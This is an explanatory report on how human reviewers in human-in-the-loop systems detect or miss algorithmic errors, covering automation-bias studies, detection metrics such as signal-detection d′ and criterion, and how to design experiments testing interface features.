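# Design features of human-in-the-loop decision systems that help people detect algorithmic errors

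## What a human reviewer is meant to catch, and why errors get past

In a human-in-the-loop decision system, an algorithm makes a recommendation on a case and a person, the reviewer, makes or confirms the final decision. Hospitals, employers and law-enforcement agencies use such systems. The organisation relies on the reviewer to reject wrong recommendations and accept correct ones. Two rates measure how well reviewers do this. The detection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that they reject, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct recommendations that they reject. Judging a reviewer requires both rates, because one who rejected everything would have a perfect detection rate but would also reject every correct recommendation.

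People sometimes expect a reviewer to do more than detect errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also lists handover, in which the person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, and synergy, in which the person and system together outperform either alone. Error detection is a more modest goal than synergy, but reviewers still struggle with it.

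### A simulated mammography reading

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard classification of breast-imaging findings that guides the next step in a patient's care. The researchers simulated an AI system that appeared to suggest a category for every image. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

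| Radiologists | Number | Mean time reading mammograms | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 129.6 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Accuracy fell steeply in every group when the suggestion was wrong. When the suggestion was right, any incorrect rating meant the radiologist had rejected it, so the false rejection rate was about 20% among the inexperienced radiologists and 18% among the very experienced. When the suggestion was wrong, a correct rating meant the radiologist had rejected it, so the detection rate was at least about 20% and 45% respectively. It may have been higher, since a radiologist could reject the suggestion and then pick another wrong category. The very experienced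 radiologists therefore rejected correct suggestions no more often than the inexperienced ones did, but they were better at telling which suggestions to suspect, an ability researchers call discrimination.

These figures may not carry over to a clinic. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the readings had no consequences for patients and that 12 errors in 40 cases far exceeds the error rate of systems in clinical use. More seriously, the researchers did not compare these readings with readings done without AI, a gap they acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. We therefore can't tell how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged on their own.

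A smaller experiment on brain scans does have that baseline. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each reviewed 20 cases twice, once with AI and once without. On the cases where the AI marked an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. So inexperienced readers did not call the scan unremarkable in 11 of 30 readings even without AI, and the false mark accounts for roughly 12 more. Thirty readings per group are too few to show whether expertise protects people completely, as this result suggests, or only partly, as the mammography figures do. In both experiments, wrong advice made less experienced reviewers worse.

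### The parts of a review workflow

An organisation can change the work around its reviewers, even though it cannot quickly give them years more practice. For experiments, that work can be divided into five parts.

A designer chooses whether the reviewer sees only a verdict or also an explanation, a confidence score or the underlying evidence. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists a category and a heatmap over the image, which they could switch off. The designer also chooses whether the verdict appears before the reviewer has formed a view, afterwards, or only on request. A routing rule may send every case to a person or only the doubtful ones, and the mix shapes what reviewers come to expect. The mammography experiment began with ten correct suggestions to make the system credible.

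The remaining parts concern the reviewer's job more than the interface. Reviewers receive instructions about their task and what the algorithm can do, and they work under rewards and penalties, whether or not anyone planned them. They also have some help, such as a reference text, a colleague or a second AI system.

In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. They were given a sample solution and told that university rules required a human check. Many went through every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants later asked for, among other things, a clear statement of their role and contact with other reviewers. The workshops collected experiences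 and design ideas, so they cannot show that either change would help reviewers detect more errors.

### How a wrong recommendation gets through

Which part of the system to change depends on why errors get past the reviewer. The same wrong decision can result when a reviewer lacks the knowledge to recognise the error, doesn't check for it, checks but starts from the recommended answer, or notices the problem but defers to the system.

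Knowledge is the hardest of these to supply. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article in a psychology magazine, gives a hypothetical example in which a diagnostic tool is right in 90% of cases and doctors are right in 80%. The example raises the question of how often those doctors could tell the tool's good diagnoses from its bad ones. That depends largely on how much work checking takes. A radiologist can inspect a marked region of an image in moments, whereas checking a full diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. In a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that the difficulty of checking a diagnosis could explain these results, but the trial did not test that explanation.

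Other reviewers know enough to catch an error but do not use that knowledge. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) used a simulation in which participants supervise the life-support system of a space capsule and an automated aid diagnoses any fault. The readings needed to verify the diagnosis stay hidden until the participant clicks on them, and each then stays open for ten seconds, so the clicks record who checked what. Manzey and colleagues report that in earlier studies of this type, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not verified it properly. Among participants who had opened all the necessary readings, only a minority made the error.

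A screen that makes the evidence easier to reach does little for the minority who open it and still follow the aid when it is wrong. Manzey and colleagues concluded from their experiments that some people actively discount the contradictory reading in favour of the aid, while others look at it and fail to take it in.

Anchoring is a subtler problem, in which reviewers start from the first answer they see and adjust too little. The recommendation can then bias their judgment even when they sincerely examine the case. When the purported AI suggested too high a BI-RADS category, the inexperienced radiologists' ratings showed a mean bias of 4.0, compared with 2.4 and 1.2 in the more experienced groups. This result is as consistent with plain copying as with anchoring, and a count of correct ratings cannot separate the two. Experimenters can come closer to separating them by withholding the recommendation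 until reviewers have recorded their own answer.

Some reviewers notice that the system disagrees with them and defer to it, which may be reasonable given what they believe. Inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment rated the system's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at a median of two, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Anyone who believed both figures would side with the system. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some radiology residents who changed a category after seeing AI output said that it had drawn their attention to a finding they had overlooked, and others said that they trusted it over their first judgment. When residents changed only their stated confidence, the main reason was trust. People also defer to human experts. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same incorrect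 advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert.

Reviewers can also defer to an algorithm because of how their organisation works. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an effective overseer needs causal power, meaning the ability to change the outcome, as well as adequate knowledge, control over their own actions and the right intentions. A reviewer whose rejections nobody acts on lacks causal power, and better explanations will not provide it.

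### Errors of commission and errors of omission

A reviewer can follow a wrong directive from the system, which is an error of commission, or miss a problem because the system did not flag it, which is an error of omission. These terms come from aviation research in the 1990s. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who studied pilots in simulated flights, used "automation bias" for both kinds of error when they arise because people let automated cues replace their own vigilant search for information.

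The psychologist Linda Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft, using a joystick to keep it on target while they watched a map and gauges for events that required a button press. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka told this group that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid missed six of 100 events and gave a wrong directive on another six.

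On the six unannounced events, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average, and students without it missed 0.18. Students obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, although the same screen showed the contrary evidence. Only one participant never obeyed a wrong directive. The students underestimated the aid, believing its directives to be about 82% accurate when they were 94% accurate, so blind faith does not explain why they followed it.

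Yet the aid improved the total score, from 83.68 correct responses to 88.67. The gain came from the 88 events on which the aid was right. On the other 12, by subtraction, the unaided students gave nearly 12 correct responses and the aided students fewer than six. Whether the aid helped depends on which events are counted, and *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), the journal article on this flight task, describes the unaided participants as the better performers. An organisation that tracks only overall accuracy could install such an aid, see accuracy rise and never learn that its people were missing more of the events the aid got wrong.

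Omission errors also occur in medicine. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, adds that the readers fixated on those cancers less often and for less time. The test set was small and the researchers had deliberately filled it with errors, but the gaze records indicate that some of these readers failed to look, which is a different problem from looking and then deferring to the AI.

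Radiologists sometimes use "commission" and "omission" in another sense. In AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023), commission means calling a normal mammogram malignant and omission means calling a malignant one normal, whatever the machine advised. Designers need Skitka's sense, in which the type of error depends on what the machine did. If an algorithm gives a verdict on every case, "normal" is itself a recommendation, and wrongly accepting it is an error of commission. If the algorithm only raises flags, any unflagged case is a possible omission, which reviewers cannot catch when they are sent only the flagged cases.

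### One wrong output, or a system that has gone wrong

A reviewer who judges each case well may still fail to notice that the algorithm performs poorly overall. Gaube and colleagues assign these two tasks to different layers of oversight. A radiologist corrects each patient's report in real time, while someone else monitors aggregate results for drift (a decline in the model's performance over time) and can order retraining.

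A person who reviews individual cases cannot easily tell when the algorithm's overall error rate has risen. Suppose a reviewer sees 20 cases a day and the error rate doubles from 5% to 10%. The expected number of errors rises from one a day to two, but even at the old rate, about a quarter of days would have two or more errors by chance. A reviewer who catches only half the errors would find one a day on average at the new rate, the same number that a perfect reviewer would have found at the old rate.

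The Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial tool that warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, was used at hundreds of American hospitals before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez recounts that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospitalisations, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw those alerts one patient at a time. Some faults never appear in a single case. Sánchez describes another audit, which found that a widely used algorithm estimated patients' need for extra care from their past health spending, and so passed over Black patients who were as ill as the white patients it selected. Each score could look plausible on its own, so the pattern became visible only when thousands of patients were compared.

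### The legal duty

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes uses in hiring, law enforcement and health care. Overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, but Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). In-Mind calls the Act's approach to oversight "at best, empirically naïve" because it relies on people to reduce risks when there is limited evidence that they do. Skitka's study is consistent with that criticism, since the students followed about two-thirds of the aid's wrong directives even though they knew it could be wrong.

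## How to measure whether reviewers catch errors

An organisation that wants a minimum detection rate has to set its own and work out how to measure it. A recommendation is right or wrong, and the reviewer accepts or rejects it, which gives four possible outcomes. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, counted all four in an experiment in which people judged whether the asking price of a used car was reasonable or too high. An AI system gave a verdict on every car and was wrong on a quarter of them. The 60 participants with the plainest screen, which showed only the AI's overall verdict, made 960 decisions. Their published percentages correspond to these counts:

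| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation right | 488 | 232 | 720 |
| Recommendation wrong | 135 | 105 | 240 |

The detection rate comes entirely from the bottom row: 105 of 240, or 43.8%. The false rejection rate comes entirely from the top row: 232 of 720, or 32.2%. Appropriate reliance is the share of all decisions on which participants accepted a correct recommendation or rejected a wrong one. Here that is 593 of 960, or 61.8%. If H is the detection rate, F the false rejection rate and w the share of recommendations that are wrong, then:

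Appropriate reliance = (1 − w)(1 − F) + wH

A reviewer's score for appropriate reliance will therefore change when the algorithm becomes more or less accurate, even if the reviewer's H and F stay the same.

### Why accuracy, agreement and trust are poor substitutes

Appropriate reliance in this experiment equals the accuracy of the final decisions, because there were only two possible verdicts and anyone who rejected a wrong verdict therefore gave the right one. Accuracy is a misleading guide to error detection because a participant who accepted all the AI's verdicts without looking at any cars would have caught no errors but scored 75%, well above the group's 61.8%.

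Schoeffer's *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* shows that people can become more accurate by following an algorithm more often, without getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a task has two options, the algorithm is right on a share a of cases, and reviewers accept a share p of its recommendations at random. Their expected accuracy is pa + (1 − p)(1 − a). If the algorithm is right 75% of the time, reviewers who accept 60% of its recommendations will be right 55% of the time on average, and those who accept 80% will be right 65% of the time.

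The agreement rate, which is the share of recommendations that reviewers accept, is even less informative. Imagine two reviewers who each accept 75 of 100 recommendations from an algorithm that is right 75 times. One accepts exactly the 75 correct recommendations. The other rejects 25 at random, which on average catches about six errors and throws out about 19 correct recommendations. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) includes a related measure, the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements with the system in which the person then adopted its answer. It counts switches to wrong answers the same as switches to right ones, so it should be used alongside measures that account for correctness.

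An agreement rate can sometimes show that a review step is failing, but not that it is working. If an algorithm is wrong on 10% of cases and reviewers reject only 2% of its recommendations, they catch at most a fifth of the errors.

Trust ratings measure error detection even less directly, because they record an attitude. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance on an AI system had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, accounting for about 18% of the variation in agreement. Even a perfect correlation would have predicted only how often people followed the advice, without distinguishing correct advice from incorrect advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, add that people may have to rely on a system they distrust, or may trust one because it happens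 to agree with them. Their review covers 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour and excludes studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching.

Reviewers' confidence can also change independently of their accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 students solve visual puzzles alone, then with the AI's answer, then with an explanation of that answer. Accuracy was 37.0%, 49.8% and 48.8% in the three stages, and mean confidence on a five-point scale was 3.66, 3.61 and 3.81. The students became more confident only after seeing the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy.

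### Separating discrimination from readiness to reject

Even the detection rate can mislead on its own, since a reviewer can raise it by rejecting more outputs, including correct ones. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using signal detection theory to separate how well a reviewer detects errors from their general tendency to report them. They argue that laws and guidelines call for oversight that reliably reduces risk, and that people cannot provide it unless they reliably detect errors. Researchers therefore need to know what affects that ability.

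In signal detection theory, every recommendation arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong recommendations arouse more on average, but the two ranges overlap, so some correct recommendations look worse than some wrong ones. The reviewer rejects any recommendation that arouses more suspicion than a certain threshold. Discrimination, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average suspicion that wrong and correct recommendations arouse. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. Langer and colleagues call the two quantities sensitivity and response bias. An experimenter can calculate both from the detection rate and the false rejection rate:

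d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A reviewer who catches 84% of errors and rejects 16% of correct recommendations therefore has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. If that reviewer grows more reluctant to reject anything, and the two rates fall to 50% and 2.3%, d′ is still 2 but c rises to 1. An instruction that reversed the change would lift the detection rate from 50% to 84%. It would look like a great success if only the detection rate were reported, but the reviewer would be no better at telling wrong recommendations from correct ones.

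If d′ is low, reviewers need better evidence or more knowledge. If c is too high, they already have some grounds for suspicion but need a reason to act on them.

Langer and colleagues want the approach to cover unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. Whoever runs the test must then choose a standard of fairness to decide which recommendations belong in the "wrong" row of the table. Testing for accuracy sometimes requires a similar choice. In the used-car experiment, three automotive experts decided which prices were reasonable, and a participant who disagreed with them counted as mistaken.

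The formulas assume that suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, and they break down when a rate is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. Each participant in the used-car experiment saw only four wrong recommendations, so many individual detection rates were bound to be 0% or 100%. Researchers can address this by pooling the participants or adding a small correction to each count, but pooling people with very different thresholds makes d′ lower than it is for a typical individual. The value of d′ also depends on the errors in the test, since almost anyone will score well if the errors are obvious enough.

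### A worked example with four interfaces

Mishra and colleagues tested whether people would judge an AI system's advice better if they could see its parts. They recruited 240 adults in Germany and Austria who had bought or evaluated used cars, and excluded professional dealers. Each participant judged 16 listings from a pool of 64. Each listing included photographs, specifications and an asking price. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model, had assessed every car three times, once from the photographs, once from the specifications and once from both. The assessment from both was the recommendation.

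The researchers assigned 60 people to each of four interfaces. One showed only the overall verdict. The others added the separate photograph and specification verdicts, a written explanation, or both. The last four columns here follow from the published percentages:

| Interface | Appropriate reliance | Correct recommendations accepted | Detection rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 61.8% | 67.8% | 43.8% | 0.31 | 0.31 |
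| With separate verdicts | 63.1% | 72.1% | 36.3% | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| With explanation | 63.9% | 71.8% | 40.0% | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| With separate verdicts and explanations | 66.9% | 77.4% | 35.4% | 0.38 | 0.56 |

For the plainest interface, the false rejection rate is 100% − 67.8% = 32.2%. The positions on the bell curve are z(43.8%) = −0.156 and z(32.2%) = −0.462. The first minus the second gives a d′ of 0.31, and half their sum with the sign reversed gives a c of 0.31. For the richest interface, the positions are −0.375 and −0.752, so d′ is 0.38 and c is 0.56.

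The richest of the four interfaces scored highest on appropriate reliance, at 66.9%, five points above the plainest. But its users caught 85 of 240 wrong recommendations, while users of the plainest caught 105, or 43.8%. The richest interface still scored higher because its users accepted many more of the correct recommendations. Raising the plainest interface's detection rate to about 64%, with false rejections unchanged, would have produced the same overall score.

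The slight rise in d′ is weak evidence of better discrimination. A rough calculation that treats every decision as independent gives a standard error of about 0.14 for the difference, twice the difference itself. But the change in c is more than three times its standard error. Mishra and colleagues reach the same conclusion by plotting the two rates against each other. The interfaces differed almost exactly as they would if people had simply agreed with the AI more often.

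The evidence that detection fell is weaker than the evidence that acceptance rose. Across the four groups, acceptance of correct recommendations differed clearly (p = 0.0008), but rejection of wrong ones did not (p = 0.218). In an exploratory analysis, the researchers compared the two groups that saw separate verdicts with the two that did not. Detection was 35.8% with the verdicts and 41.9% without them (p = 0.040). Explanations had no detectable effect on detection, which was 37.7% with them and 40.0% without them.

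Showing the separate verdicts changed behaviour only when the verdicts agreed. On those cars, it raised acceptance of correct recommendations from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut detection of wrong ones from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts conflicted, both rates stayed almost the same. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right on 75% of them whether or not its verdicts agreed, so agreement did not make a recommendation more likely to be right. People appear to have treated agreement as a reason to trust the AI, even though both verdicts came from the same model and could share its mistakes. The researchers could not establish why, and they did not record whether participants looked at the separate verdicts.

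The richest interface is 9.6 percentage points more accurate than the plainest when the AI's recommendation is correct and 8.4 points less accurate when it is wrong. If those rates stayed fixed, the richest interface would be less accurate overall once the share of wrong recommendations, w, exceeded about 53%, the point at which 9.6(1 − w) = 8.4w. Few organisations would keep an algorithm that was wrong so often, but reviewers might see a similar mix if a routing rule sent them only the most doubtful cases. The rates would probably change in practice, because how often errors occur affects how readily people reject recommendations.

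### Recording an answer before and after the advice

Participants in the used-car experiment saw the AI's verdict from the start, so nobody knows which of them changed their minds. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures for experiments that record one answer before the recommendation appears and another afterwards:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases on which the first answer was wrong and the recommendation was correct, the share on which the reviewer switched to the correct answer.
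- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases on which the first answer was correct and the recommendation was wrong, the share on which the reviewer kept the correct answer.

RSR measures something that the detection rate cannot isolate, namely how often a wrong recommendation talks reviewers out of an answer they already had right. But the two measures together cover only part of the work. Suppose a reviewer judges 100 cases, with these starting points:

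| First answer | Recommendation | Cases | Included in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 60 | Neither measure |
| Wrong | Correct | 20 | RAIR |
| Correct | Wrong | 10 | RSR |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Neither measure |

If the reviewer keeps seven of the ten correct answers that the recommendation contradicts, RSR is 70%. But the algorithm made 20 errors, and if the reviewer catches none of the ten on which their first answer was also wrong, the detection rate is only 35%. RSR leaves out these ten errors, which the reviewer was least equipped to notice. An organisation needs the detection rate to know how many errors get through, but RSR is more useful to a designer who wants to know whether the recommendation is causing the misses.

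Evaluators also need to read the two measures together. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that listed influential features, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. RAIR alone would have made the examples look helpful, when participants may only have become more willing to follow any advice. The sizes of both effects are uncertain because the confidence intervals were wide, from 0.3% to 32.9% for the gain in RAIR and from 1.0% to 24.6% for the loss in RSR.

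Small denominators contribute to this kind of uncertainty. Someone who sees four wrong recommendations may have started with the correct answer on only one of them, so their RSR can only be 0% or 100%. If a person's first answers always match the recommendations, both measures are undefined because they divide zero by zero.

When there are more than two possible answers, a reviewer can reject the algorithm's error and still be wrong. Participants in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) had to choose between the common cold, influenza and dengue. If the algorithm labelled a dengue patient as having a cold, a participant who first answered influenza and kept that answer would have rejected the error but misdiagnosed the patient. The detection rate would count this case as a success, and neither RAIR nor RSR would include it.

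Cohen and colleagues avoid this by measuring error recovery, the share of wrong AI answers that people reject and replace with the correct one. Detection and recovery are both worth reporting, because a rejection followed by the wrong replacement is useless if the reviewer's answer is final but may still help if every rejection goes to a colleague for a second look.

Any before-and-after design records a first answer, which makes people think about the case before they see the recommendation and may change how they treat it. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this sequential procedure and four showed the advice alongside the task, with some overlap between the categories. Rates from the sequential experiments may not apply to a workplace where the recommendation is on the screen from the start.

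### What reviewers would have decided alone

A low detection rate can mean that the algorithm misled reviewers, or that they would have got those cases wrong anyway, as inexperienced readers in the brain-scan experiment sometimes did without AI. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to compare decisions made with and without the algorithm on the same cases.

Mishra and colleagues had no unassisted group, so they did not measure how well people priced cars by themselves. They describe the AI as more accurate than the average participant, which is plausible. Suppose people working alone would have judged 60% of the cars correctly, whether the AI was right or wrong about them. The richest interface would then have raised their accuracy from 60% to 77.4% on the cars the AI got right and cut it from 60% to 35.4% on the others. Overall accuracy would still have risen from 60% to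 66.9%, even though reviewers would have done much worse on the cars where they were most needed. If people alone would have been right on only 35% of the cars that the AI got wrong, the same 35.4% detection rate would indicate no harm.

A second experiment by Cohen and colleagues did include people working alone. They gave 100 students ten hard visual puzzles each, chosen so that the AI was wrong on four. Students without AI solved 24.6%, and the four groups with AI solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. Error recovery in the assisted groups ranged from 16.2% to 37.5%. Students who solve only a quarter of the puzzles unaided have little chance of correcting the AI's wrong answers, so their inability to solve the puzzles probably explains a good part of the low recovery rates.

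It is hard to say how much, because the 24.6% covers all ten puzzles and the relevant baseline is unaided accuracy on the four that the AI got wrong. Those four may have been harder or easier than the rest. They may also have differed between groups, because the groups did not all receive answers from the same AI model. An overall unaided score is therefore a poor substitute for a baseline on the same cases.

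An unassisted baseline is just as necessary when a second AI system helps the raters, because assisted raters can be more accurate overall than unassisted raters and still correct fewer of the model's errors.

### The cost of each mistake, and of the time to find it

Accuracy gives equal weight to missed errors and false rejections, though they are rarely equally bad. A missed cancer, for example, is usually far worse than an unnecessary follow-up scan. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so an evaluation of a review step has to account for the harm each kind of mistake causes.

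In the used-car results, the richest interface leads to about 72 fewer false rejections and about 21 more missed errors than the plainest per 1,000 recommendations, of which 250 are wrong. It is the better choice only if a missed error is less than about three and a half times as harmful as a false rejection. If only 5% of recommendations were wrong and reviewers' error rates stayed the same, it would lead to about 91 fewer false rejections and about four more missed errors per 1,000, and the threshold would rise to about 22 times.

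Signal detection theory also gives the threshold that minimises the expected cost, if the organisation can estimate the two costs:

Best c = (1/d′) × ln[((1 − w)/w) × (cost of a false rejection / cost of a missed error)]

The richest interface produced a d′ of 0.38. At that level, the best c is about 2.9 when a quarter of recommendations are wrong and a missed error does as much harm as a false rejection. A reviewer with that threshold would accept almost everything, which is why blind acceptance outscored every group in the experiment. If a missed error did ten times as much harm as a false rejection, the best c would be about −3.2, and the reviewer should reject almost everything. In both cases, discrimination is so weak that the best policy is close to a blanket rule, and looking at the individual car adds very little. Changing the reviewers' threshold can reduce the harm from their mistakes,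 but their judgment becomes worthwhile only if d′ rises.

Review time also matters when comparing ways to catch errors. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, a review step that takes one minute per case and catches 40% of errors covers 60 cases an hour, containing three errors on average, and catches 1.2 of them. A step that takes two minutes and catches 60% covers 30 cases, containing 1.5 errors on average, and catches 0.9. An organisation with more cases than its reviewers can check would therefore catch more errors with the quicker step, while one that must review every case would catch more with the slower step but need twice the hours. If a person could decide a case unaided in the same two minutes, the algorithm saves no labour, and the organisation can justify using it only if the final decisions are better than those its reviewers would have made alone.

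## How to set up an experiment on one feature

Suppose an insurer's algorithm reads claim files and recommends paying or refusing each claim, and a reviewer makes the final decision. The insurer wants to know whether reviewers would catch more wrong recommendations if the screen also showed the policy clause the algorithm relied on. The insurer can test this with an experiment that adds the clause to the screen and changes nothing else.

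### Which errors the feature should expose

The insurer should first list the errors that the clause could help reviewers detect. A reviewer who sees the clause might notice that the algorithm applied a flood exclusion to a burst pipe, but the clause won't help if the algorithm overlooked a receipt on page 40 of the file. Testing mostly misapplied exclusions would overstate how useful the feature will be in daily work, while testing mostly overlooked receipts would understate it. The insurer can include both kinds of error in roughly the proportions its algorithm produces, and predict that detection will rise only for misapplied exclusions. If detection rises equally for both, the clause has probably just made reviewers more suspicious.

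The size of the planted errors also affects the detection rate. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos and had experts check the assessments. The experts caught 29% of the errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. They also caught more false positives (51%) than false negatives (40%). With the same experts and the same screen, a study that planted only four-point errors would have reported almost twice the detection rate of one that planted only two-point errors.

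### Reliable answers, and real or constructed errors

Each test case needs an answer more reliable than the reviewers' own. Two senior assessors could decide every claim independently, without seeing the algorithm's recommendation, and a third could settle their disagreements. A few mistakes in this answer key can greatly distort the measured detection rate because wrong recommendations are a minority. Suppose the algorithm is wrong on 10 of 100 claims, and the key mislabels five of its 90 correct recommendations as wrong. A perfect reviewer would then reject only 10 of the 15 recommendations labeled wrong, for a detection rate of 67%.

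The experimenter can use the algorithm's own mistakes or construct wrong recommendations. Cohen and colleagues used the AI's own mistakes in their puzzle experiments. Real mistakes resemble the ones people will see in use, but they may be scarce. If the insurer's algorithm errs on 2% of claims, the assessors must decide roughly 1,500 claims to encounter 30 errors.

Constructed errors are easier to obtain than real ones, and they allow a cleaner comparison. Half the participants can see a claim with the right recommendation and half the same claim with the wrong one, so the wrong cases are no harder than the correct ones. But invented errors may be implausible. If the screen also shows a reason for the recommendation, the experimenter has to invent that too, and a clumsy reason can reveal the error. Of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 15 used an actual AI system and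 seven simulated one. The insurer could compromise by collecting the few real errors it knows of and constructing more like them.

### The share of wrong recommendations

At an error rate of 2%, a participant who judged 30 claims would see 0.6 errors on average. Experimenters therefore raise the share of errors, which saves a great deal of money but also changes how people behave. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people missed the event they were looking for less often, and raised more false alarms, as it became more common. In one experiment, they missed more than half of the events when 10% of cases contained one. They were labelling cases rather than checking an algorithm, so the size of the effect may differ for reviewers. Still, a detection rate from a test in which a quarter or half of the recommendations are wrong probably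 overstates what the same reviewers would catch at 2%.

A high share of errors does less harm to a comparison between two screens, since both groups face it. But the comparison can still mislead if the share changes how people use the feature. Reviewers who see an error every few minutes may read the clause each time, while those who see one a week may stop reading it. The insurer can check for this by giving some participants a lower share of errors, though this requires many more people.

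### Three groups, assigned at random

The insurer needs one group that decides claims unaided, one that sees only the recommendation, and one that sees the recommendation with the clause. If these groups decided correctly on 60%, 40% and 50% of the claims where the algorithm is wrong, the recommendation alone would lower accuracy on those claims by 20 percentage points, and adding the clause would restore 10 of them. Without the unaided group, the insurer could not tell that the clause makes up for only half of the drop.

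The experimenter has to assign reviewers to groups at random. If reviewers could choose the new screen, the most conscientious might volunteer for it, and they would probably have caught more errors anyway. Comparing this month's reviewers with last month's is also unreliable, because the claims may have changed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper that sets out 33 guidelines for experiments of this kind, recommends measuring expertise and familiarity with AI beforehand and balancing the groups on both. It also recommends keeping the screens identical except for the feature, with a placeholder on the screen that lacks it.

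If something else changes along with the feature, random assignment can't separate their effects. In the second experiment by Cohen and colleagues, the group that saw written explanations got answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, while the group that saw probabilities got answers from DCNet, a system built for visual puzzles. Any difference in error recovery between those groups could come from the format or from the kinds of mistakes the two systems made.

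Online participants assigned to work unaided can still consult a chatbot in another window, which would inflate the measured baseline for unassisted performance. For this reason, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, blocked pasting into their study page and monitored clicks and time.

### What to register in advance

Before collecting data, experimenters can preregister the study by recording its hypotheses, outcomes and planned analysis in a public, dated record. This keeps them from trying several outcomes and reporting only the one that came out well. They should list detection and false rejection separately, because a single accuracy figure can rise while detection falls, as happened in the used-car experiment. Under the 2026 guidelines, a study should have one primary outcome. The insurer could choose detection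 and state the largest rise in false rejections it would tolerate.

The record should also include the exact definition of detection, because the result can depend on it. In *EduPanel*, experts gave their own ratings and also stated whether they agreed with the AI's. Their stated disagreements caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of correct outputs, so they distinguished the two fairly well. But they revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI's output was wrong and 17% where it was right, so counting only revisions would have shown almost no difference.

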